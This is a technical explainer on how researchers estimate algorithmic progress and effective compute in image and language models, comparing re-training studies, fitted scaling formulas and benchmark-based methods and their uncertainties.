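# Algorithmic progress estimates and what they say about researchers' contribution to AI beyond compute

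## What effective compute means

AI models improve partly because developers train them with more computation and partly because developers find better ways of training. Research on algorithmic progress tries to measure the second cause separately. The usual method compares an older way of training with a newer one by estimating how much less computation the newer one needs to produce an equally good model. If it needs a third as much, it has a compute-efficiency gain of 3, and each arithmetic operation used in the newer way counts as three operations in the older way. Effective compute is the total number of operations counted this way.

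The first estimates of this sort were for image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Forecasters use such figures. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of advanced AI originally had a median date of around 2050. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho relays the criticism that this was perhaps more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated progress in methods.

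Estimates of algorithmic progress also matter for policy. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, takes effective compute as its main input and cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, as an industry use of the same idea. Any rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute loosens as methods improve, because a developer can stay under the threshold and still match earlier models trained above it.

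### Gradient descent and the research loop

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next word, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and no person picks the final weights.

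Before gradient descent begins, people choose the training recipe, which consists of the architecture, the optimizer, the settings, and the data and its preparation. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, for example, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) chose the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and an update rule called Adam. They set most runs to 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) at each step. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well enough.

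Recipes come from a slower process, the research loop, in which researchers propose a change, train trial models with and without it, and keep it if it helps. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses separate equations for the research loop and the training run. In one equation, research labour, now with help from AI systems, produces algorithmic efficiency, defined as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In another, algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce capability.

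Gradient descent and the research loop also require different resources. Gradient descent uses the compute of the training run, while the research loop requires salaries and the compute of all the trial runs, including failed ones. The usual measures leave out the resources used by the research loop. Hernandez and Brown count only the final run of an already optimized model.

### Training compute and scaling laws

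Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large runs usually cost tens of millions of dollars and can take months of machine time, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so developers want to predict the result before they spend the money.

Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb for counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. A network with $N$ weights performs about $2N$ operations to process one token and about $4N$ more to work out how to adjust the weights, for a total of $6N$ per token. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore uses about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.7 \times 10^{12}$, or roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP.

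The score that gradient descent pushes down is the loss. For a language model it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of very different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and found that loss falls as a power of compute:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.05$$

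Here $C$ is training compute, $C_0$ is a fitted constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Fitted formulas like this are called scaling laws. This one assumes enough data and a well-chosen model size for each compute budget, and it held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4 percent, and using ten times as much lowers it by about 11 percent.

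Ho and colleagues start from a later version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. It gives the loss as $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. All these formulas are fits to experiments, and a different recipe gives a different curve. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why loss should follow a power law.

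### The gain as a leftward shift

On a plot of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, each recipe gives a rising curve. A better recipe reaches each level of performance with less compute, so its curve lies further to the left, and the size of that shift is the compute-efficiency gain. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) defines the gain as the compute that recipe A needs to reach some loss, divided by the compute that recipe B needs to reach the same loss. The older recipe is called the reference recipe, and a gain should be reported with its reference because the choice changes the result. A new recipe might show a gain of 3 against one from 2020 and of 1.2 against last year's.

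Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer's largest training run grows from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP while its researchers find a recipe that needs a third of the compute for the same performance. Training compute has risen 10-fold and the efficiency gain is 3, so effective compute has risen 30-fold, from $10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer would have needed $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the new model with the old recipe.

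The scaling law converts these factors back into loss. With an exponent of 0.05, the tenfold compute lowers the loss by 10.9 percent, the better recipe alone would lower it by 5.3 percent, and together they lower it by 15.6 percent. In the other direction, a recipe that lowers the loss by 1 percent at equal compute gets a gain of $(1/0.99)^{20}$, about 1.22, because the exponent enters as $1/0.05 = 20$. Small errors in the measured loss therefore become large errors in the gain, and halving the assumed exponent squares the estimate.

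Hernandez and Brown applied the idea to the largest training runs of 2012 to 2018. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold, and they credited algorithmic progress with a further factor of 25, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They meant the compute needed to scale up 2012 models, with more weights, more data and some tuning but no new ideas, until they matched the models of 2018. They first considered asking what an elite team of 2012 could have done with a huge amount of compute, but dropped that version because nobody can observe it. The factor of 25 came from image classification, and they thought it was probably too low for the tasks on which developers were using the most compute.

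Distillation does not fit this picture well. A small model learns from the outputs of a large one and reaches nearly the same level with little compute, but the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large model. The curve moves left, yet a developer whose biggest run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass the best model that a run of that size has produced. Epoch AI's Anson Ho accepts that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down here.

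### Spending, hardware and recipe

The tenfold rise in training compute in the example might have come from spending five times as much money on chips that do twice as much arithmetic per dollar. Effective compute then grows 30-fold, the product of 5 from spending, 2 from cheaper hardware and 3 from the recipe. *GATE* uses the same split, measuring hardware efficiency in FLOP per dollar and software efficiency in effective FLOP per FLOP. Better hardware helps only when the developer buys new chips, while a better recipe also gets more effective compute out of the chips it already owns.

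Spending is currently the largest of the compute factors. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The periods differ, but 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, which roughly matches the growth in training compute. Another Epoch AI analysis puts that growth at about 4.2-fold a year and attributes 1.69-fold to using more chips, 1.53-fold to longer runs and 1.41-fold to faster chips.

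Hernandez and Brown remark that the number of chips a developer can usefully run in parallel on one model is partly a scientific question. Some of the growth that appears to come from spending therefore also depends on research.

### Two assumptions

The 30-fold figure assumes that the shift is the same size at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption by making the gain a function of compute, $f(C)$. The newer recipe with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the older recipe with compute $C$. A single number such as 3 is correct everywhere only if $f$ is constant, which means the two curves are parallel.

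The gain from a new recipe need not be the same at every level of compute. Suppose the new recipe raises the scaling exponent from 0.05 to 0.055, and its gain is 3 at the point where the old recipe uses $10^{24}$ FLOP. The gain then grows in proportion to $C^{0.09}$, where $C$ is the old recipe's compute. At $10^{25}$ FLOP it is 3.7. Below about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP it is less than 1, so the old recipe is better. A researcher who tested both recipes only in trial runs that small would have rejected the one that is better at larger scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports several changes to the standard transformer whose gains rose with compute, up to 1.55-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP for the best of them. Ho and colleagues, whose main estimate treats progress as a steady multiplication of effective compute, warn that some improvements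 probably fade as models grow, while others do little until models are large.

The definition also assumes that performance has one stable measure. Loss depends on the test text and on how the software splits text into tokens, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to the constants in their formula. Gundlach and colleagues point out that losses are also hard to compare across different bodies of text, which makes improvements in the data hard to measure. On benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, models reach top scores too soon for anyone to follow a long trend. Developers can also train towards a test, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. Anson Ho of Epoch AI discounts the estimates of fast progress for this reason, but only slightly, since models do generalize to some extent.

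One narrow measure of algorithmic progress is the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut this time 700-fold by 2026. They add that a fuller account would include what models can do beyond predicting text and allow for the dependence on scale.

### The share of the recipe and the work of researchers

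Even where both assumptions hold well enough, people disagree about what fraction of the improvement comes from the recipe. Because the factors multiply, their contributions can be compared using logarithms. In the 30-fold example, the recipe accounts for $\log 3 / \log 30$, or 32 percent, and compute for the other 68 percent. Hernandez and Brown's factors of 25 for the recipe and 300,000 for compute give the recipe about 20 percent. Ho and colleagues estimate a 22,000-fold gain from recipes and a roughly million-fold growth in compute between 2014 and 2023, which gives the recipe about 42 percent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements were worth only 7.5-fold while compute grew close to 5,000-fold, with large differences between developers in addition. The disagreement is real, although the estimates are not directly comparable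 because they cover different periods and use different methods.

A compute-efficiency gain does not by itself show how much searching researchers did. A threefold gain may come from one lucky change or follow a thousand failed trials. If the gain grows with scale, a larger budget raises it without any new ideas. The gain may also reflect better data, which Ho and colleagues cannot separate from better use of the same data. It also misses some research, since Gundlach and colleagues list work that makes training more stable, or faster on the same hardware, while barely changing the number of FLOP. One candidate for measuring the search itself is optimization power, which is how improbable a result would be, in bits, under a stated baseline distribution of outcomes.

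## The case for steady algorithmic progress in image models

Image classification gave researchers their first long record of compute-efficiency gains. The standard test was ImageNet, in which a program learns from 1.28 million labelled photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet was more accurate on ImageNet than any earlier system and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Many later designers published their code, so anyone could retrain their models and count the operations that training took.

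### Training the old models again

Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute each of 15 open models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They used top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the right category is among the model's five best guesses. The target was 79.1 percent, the score of the standard open version of AlexNet. (The original paper had reported 83.0 percent.) They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images, and the number of passes through the training set, or epochs.

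AlexNet needed 90 epochs of training at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, which is 44 times less compute in total. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, lists totals of about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP for AlexNet and $6 \times 10^{15}$ for EfficientNet-b0. A 44-fold reduction in seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule that transistor density doubles every two years, gives about an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

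| Record holder | Published | Saving in epochs | Saving per image | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The 16-month figure is an average over five uneven jumps. No model in the sample beat GoogLeNet's record for two and a half years, and then four models raised it tenfold in about two years. Some newer models were worse than AlexNet by this measure. For example, VGG-11 reached a higher final accuracy but used 38 percent more compute to get to AlexNet's level.

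Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was probably too low. AlexNet's designers had tuned it for roughly the target accuracy. Later designers aimed higher, so their models passed the target early in training, a phase few people tune for. The copy of AlexNet used as the baseline also started from better initial weights than the original, which reduced the compute it needed. Counting operations also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier.

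"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" argues that its estimate understates progress, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own advance over earlier methods. The paper uses the board game Go as an example: scaling up DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, to the level of the later program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. It guesses that new capabilities might represent a further 100-fold gain or more, but nobody did the training runs that would test this.

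Two details of the experiment, however, made the measured gain larger. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The training schedule mattered even more. Many models had crossed the target at exactly epoch 31, when the usual schedule cuts the size of each weight adjustment tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed that schedule for every model except AlexNet. This change often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

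### Checks in other tasks, and the 7.5 million

A second accuracy target gave a similar rate. Hernandez and Brown found that a version of EfficientNet matched the 92.9 percent accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 model, with a tenth of the compute, which implies that the compute required halved every 17 months. But the compute totals that OpenAI lists for the two models differ by a factor of 23, which would put the halving time nearer a year, so this check is weaker than it looks.

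Progress outside image classification looked faster. In 2017, the transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute and a 2016 system with 9 times less. In Go, AlphaZero reached the level of AlphaGo Zero about a year later with 8 times less compute. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with 5 times less compute two months after the first version. Hernandez and Brown give the game results less weight because each covers a short period and mostly one research group. The first Dota run also used more compute because the game's makers kept changing the game during training.

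These faster rates support Hernandez and Brown's boldest estimate, a 7.5 million-fold rise in effective compute. To calculate it, they used the 2018 record holder's 25-fold efficiency gain, because their figures for the largest training runs end in that year. That gain was measured on small image classifiers, while the largest runs of the time trained systems such as AlphaZero. They justified applying it to those runs by citing the faster gains in translation and games. They call this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

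### One threshold, one benchmark

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected to measuring progress against a fixed performance target (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*). If the target is easy, early models can reach it with a modest increase in compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. If the target is hard, an early model might not reach it with any amount of compute, and the measured gain grows without limit.

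To show the effect, they estimated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess. It was 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 7.5 at 70, 6.7 at 80, 5.4 at 84 and 0.7 at 88. The estimates differ by roughly a factor of ten, but most of the drop comes between 84 and 88 percent, close to the best accuracy of the day. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 63 percent. Near that level, these estimates give a halving time of under eight months, while Hernandez and Brown measured 16, so the choice of target cannot explain most of the difference between the two studies.

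Relying on one benchmark is another weakness. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted a lot of money and on which everyone agreed that progress had been large. They expected similar rates on similar tasks, but acknowledged that the same techniques might bring only small gains on others, such as some reasoning problems.

### Fitting a formula to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an existing collection of 124 image models rather than train new ones. They recorded each model's accuracy on ImageNet, year, number of training images and training compute. Most papers do not report compute, so they estimated it from the design of the network and the number of images processed, or from the training time and the speed of the chips. They took at most three models from any paper. They left out re-implementations, whose reported accuracy they did not trust, and models designed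 by automated search, because these probably scale differently. The last rule excludes designs like EfficientNet, the model behind the figure of 44.

Their formula treats accuracy $P$ as the product of two fractions, one limited by compute and one by data:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}}\log(\text{compute})$$

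$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(\text{year}-2012) + \beta_{\text{data}}\log(\text{data})$$

$C$ and $D$ are the logarithms of effective compute and effective data, measured as multiples of AlexNet's, so both are zero for AlexNet. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. When accuracy is high, the formula approximates the usual scaling law, with one error term that shrinks as compute grows and another that shrinks as data grows. Here, both terms also shrink with each calendar year, and Erdil and Besiroglu call this yearly reduction algorithmic progress.

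The fitted numbers for AlexNet are $C = 0.889$ and $D = 1.783$, so the formula predicts an accuracy of $0.71 \times 0.86$, or 61 percent, which is close to its actual accuracy. The fitted $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ is 0.159 and $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ is 0.154, so each year adds 0.159 to $C$, while doubling the compute adds $0.154 \times \log 2$, or 0.107. A year of better recipes is therefore equivalent to about one and a half doublings of compute, or one doubling every eight months.

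Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to 100 random resamplings of the data to see how much the estimate varied. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95 percent interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over seven years, the average compounds to a gain of about 670-fold, while the slow end of the interval gives 10-fold and the fast end more than 10 million-fold. Epoch AI notes in its summary that Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months falls inside the interval, but this is weak agreement because the interval is so wide.

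The sample was too small to pin down the effect of data, and without extra constraints about 5 percent of the resamplings gave unrealistic values for it. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added a mild preference for coefficients near zero. They also assumed a constant yearly improvement, because most of their models came from the later years and a separate estimate for each year would have been too noisy. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant. Their study therefore assumes steady progress in image models, while the other study's steady rate is an average over five jumps.

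One finding came out more clearly. The yearly improvement in the use of data was 0.019, with an interval that includes zero, so most of the measured progress lets a model do more with the same compute and little of it lets a model learn from fewer images. In their decomposition of the accuracy gains, compute-saving progress explains four to eleven times as much as data-saving progress. (They also credit compute and better recipes about equally for the overall rise in accuracy.)

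Erdil and Besiroglu count only distinct images as data, so for them a model that learns in 4 epochs (passes over the same images) instead of 90 has saved compute. Hernandez and Brown seem to disagree because they describe the saving in epochs, which makes up half or more of several gains in their table, as data efficiency.

### What each method can and cannot see

Re-running the models measures progress directly. The same people train every model on the same images and count the operations, so mistaken compute estimates in other papers don't affect the result. But the method works only for a level of accuracy that the old model reached, and it tests the new model far below the scale its designers intended.

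Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network for reading handwritten zip codes and cut its error by more than half with no extra compute or data. A miniature vision transformer, a newer type of image model, did badly with the same small amount of compute.

Hernandez and Brown also trained nearly all their models with one standard procedure, so they mostly measured progress in architectures, but training procedures were improving too. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a set of small refinements, most of them to training, raised ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 75.3 to 79.3 percent while operations per image rose only from 3.9 to 4.3 billion. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) later reached 80.4 percent with the unchanged 2015 design, but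 their training run was more demanding, so extra compute accounts for part of the gain.

AlgoPerf, a current benchmark described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), tests the training algorithm, which Hernandez and Brown held fixed. Entrants change only that algorithm, keep the network and data the same, and compete to reach a set accuracy in the least elapsed time, rather than with the fewest operations. Two of the benchmark's nine tasks use ImageNet.

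Fitting published results covers more of the recipe, because it uses each model as its designers trained it, at full scale and with their best settings. It can also estimate what an old recipe would have needed to match a new one, which would have been too expensive to test. But the estimates depend entirely on the formula, which assumes that all recipes of a given year are equally good apart from random noise.

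Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains why that assumption can mislead. Developers test a recipe in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on it. If those with better recipes also train on more data, the fit attributes the recipe's gains to the data, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. If they use less data because a good recipe needs less, progress looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second. The size of these errors depends on how much recipes differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume. The simulations used language-model data, but Whitfill says the problem affects nearly all estimates from published results and recommends controlled experiments.

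Besides the low target, Erdil and Besiroglu give another reason for getting nine months where Hernandez and Brown got 16. They argue that re-running an old model on modern software gives it the benefit of faster libraries, which hides some of the progress. This can explain only a small part of the difference, because a faster library does more operations per second but does not change how many operations a network needs. It affects only the models whose compute they worked out from training time. The choice of models may matter as much, though neither pair tested that.

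### How the estimates have held up

In 2020 OpenAI announced a public list of efficiency records and invited submissions, but its newest ImageNet entry is EfficientNet, from May 2019. No newer estimate seems to have replaced the nine-month one either. *GATE* uses it as 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5-fold, a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, still uses it as the only vision figure and pools it with three others that range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The vision figure is close to the one Ho and colleagues found for language models, but they reused the same fitting approach, so any bias in the method would probably affect both.

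Later experiments cast doubt on a smooth trend. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, reported that it needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same performance. ResNets are convolutional networks, and in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a newer network of that type and matched the reported results of vision transformers at comparable compute. Much of the 2020 gain may have come from comparing the vision transformer with an older convolutional network.

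*Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (Shahriar, 2026) compared nine small image models from 2016 to 2024 under one protocol. A 2024 MobileNet used three times as many operations per image as its 2019 predecessor and was slightly less accurate on all three test sets. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 record holder, still offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and resource use on each test set. This is a single preprint with one training run per setting, and it measures the resources needed to run a model, not to train it. But it suggests that progress on small image models slowed after 2019, which a constant yearly rate cannot show.

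Progress could slow before researchers ran out of possible savings. *GATE* roughly calculates the least compute that could train an ImageNet classifier, which implies that a vision transformer trained with $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP could have been trained with about ten orders of magnitude less. Saving that much would take 25 years at 0.4 orders a year, but *GATE* gives better than even odds only to the next four orders, or about ten years of progress.

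## The case for steady algorithmic progress in language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu. They used the same approach as the nine-month estimate for image models, fitting a formula to published results instead of retraining old models. The published record was long because researchers were already testing language models on the same few texts years before the transformer existed.

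### Fitting a formula to 231 models

Ho and colleagues used three such texts. Penn Treebank consists mainly of newspaper articles. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 come from Wikipedia and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Papers usually report the result as perplexity, which is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

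They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They could use a model only if they knew its perplexity, publication date, number of weights and number of training tokens, which left about 231. In the main analysis they used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more.

They took the 2022 scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ with effective values that also grow with time:

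$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the publication date, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the fitted yearly growth rates. If effective weights double every 20 months, a model with 1 billion weights published five years after the reference year has 8 billion effective weights, because 60 months contain three doublings.

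Training compute is about $6ND$, so doublings of effective weights and doublings of effective data add up. If effective weights double every 20 months and effective data every 14 months, then 140 months contain 7 doublings of the first and 10 of the second. Effective compute doubles 17 times in that period, or once every 8.2 months. In general, with $T_N$, $T_D$ and $T_C$ as the doubling times of effective weights, data and compute,

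$$T_C = \frac{1}{1/T_N + 1/T_D}$$

$T_C$ is also the time in which the compute needed for a fixed loss halves.

Nobody knows the right version of this formula in advance, so Ho and colleagues tried about 90. Some gave each test text its own constants or its own rate of progress, some allowed progress only in the use of weights or only in the use of data, and some let the scaling exponents change over time. They compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fit the formula to every model except one, predicted that model's result, and repeated this for each model. The version they chose gives each test text its own $A$ and $B$ but has a single rate of progress. Its prediction error was 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the version with the lowest error, which had two more parameters.

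In the chosen version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a compute-efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of about 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Ho and colleagues found slower progress in most of the other kinds of algorithm they looked at, such as solvers for planning and logic problems, where better methods were worth a doubling of compute every one to two years.

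### How firm the eight months are

The central estimate of the halving time changes little with the method. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, and a version that allows for differences in vocabulary size gives 8.0. Ho and colleagues also made a cruder check without a formula, looking for later models that matched the loss of a well-known older one with less compute. This gave halving times of 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. These three estimates differ by up to a factor of 2.5, which is why Ho and colleagues preferred the fitted formula.

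The fit gives a much less certain estimate of where the progress came from. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective weights only about every twelve years, roughly the reverse of what Erdil and Besiroglu found for images. But neither rate is significantly different from zero by the usual statistical standard. The fit can attribute more progress to weights only by attributing less to data, and only the total is stable. In later work, Anson Ho, the first author, reports that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain to weights.

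Steady progress is partly an assumption, because the formula has a single constant growth rate. Ho and colleagues tested it by allowing the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the change for every year they tried, but the difference was large only for 2017. They see no strong evidence of a speed-up and warn that the test could easily have missed a modest one.

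The transformer dates from 2017, so a jump in progress around then would be natural. Ho and colleagues estimated that the switch to transformers gave a 7.2-fold gain (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average pace and perhaps a fifth of the total. They could not confirm that progress was equally fast without transformers. The same fit on older designs alone gives a doubling time of 8.8 months, but its interval, from minus 30.6 to 34.8 months, is too wide to rule out much.

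Ho and colleagues doubt that changes in how researchers run the tests could explain the eight-month estimate, because one year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10 percent in the fit, more than they think such changes plausibly could. Longer context is harder to rule out as an explanation. Newer models read more of the preceding text before they predict the next token, and by a rough calculation the resulting yearly drop in loss was 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues suggest counting longer context as algorithmic progress, which is reasonable, but then a good part of the trend might come from this one change.

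The abstract of the paper's earlier preprint gives a 95 percent interval of around 5 to 14 months, while in the 2024 NeurIPS version Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of around 2 to 22 months. With the same evidence, a 90 percent interval should be narrower than a 95 percent one, so their uncertainty must have grown considerably. In yearly terms, the range went from roughly 2- to 5-fold to roughly 1.5- to 64-fold.

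Anson Ho gives some of the history in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his 2026 survey of such estimates. Whitfill found a bug in the code, but it changed the numbers little. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval and left the central estimate the same. The survey lists that interval as 1.5- to 64-fold a year, which matches the 2 to 22 months when converted, but labels it a 95 percent interval.

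### The 22,000-fold gain

A halving time of about eight months compounds to a very large gain over several years. Ho and colleagues calculated that better recipes improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute grew even faster. They started from 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. Later papers often give other dates. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, describe the same 22,000-fold gain as occurring between 2012 and 2023, the span of the whole dataset. The implied pace is about 3.0-fold a year over nine years, but about 2.5-fold over eleven.

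The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving every 7.5 months gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, while the main estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold. The ends of the narrower interval, 14.3 and 4.5 months, give about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

Ho and colleagues call their calculation naive and point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They would not expect to find one, because the 2014 counterpart of a recent model trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP would have needed more than $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and nobody then trained anything close to that size. The absence of such a pair therefore doesn't count against the 22,000-fold figure, but it does mean that the figure depends entirely on the formula, including the assumption that a gain measured on small models carries over to large ones. Ho and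 colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger old one.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The 2024 study stops in 2023 and measures only how well models predict text. Developers now care more about tasks such as mathematics and programming, but the benchmarks for these are useful for only a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, such that

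$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the one Erdil and Besiroglu used, and $\alpha_b$ describes how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. On this scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the capability of the best available model has risen by about 0.55 a year.

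To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that a model's capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training compute $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ (which no longer stands for a benchmark) measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated $k$ from families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough public data. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. They used that slope to calculate $b$ for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A developer who kept the recipe fixed would have needed about 6 times as much compute each year ($e^{0.297/0.168}$) to get the same improvement.

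The uncertainty is large because $k$ is in the exponent. Llama and Llama 2 give gains of 5-fold and 4-fold a year, while the flatter slope of Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The main estimate leaves out distilled models, and including them changed it only to about 5-fold a year. The gain was larger, about 9-fold a year with a range of 3 to 40, when measured on the models with the best recipe at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable. The formula also assumes the same gain at every scale of compute, and there was not enough data to test that.

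### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress means reaching a capability that some model already has, but with less compute. Its rate determines how soon a small company can reproduce what a large one did last year. Frontier progress means getting beyond the best existing models by improving the recipe, which determines how much further the leaders get if their compute stops growing. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures only catch-up progress. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Anson Ho's survey credits the estimate to Aaron Scher.

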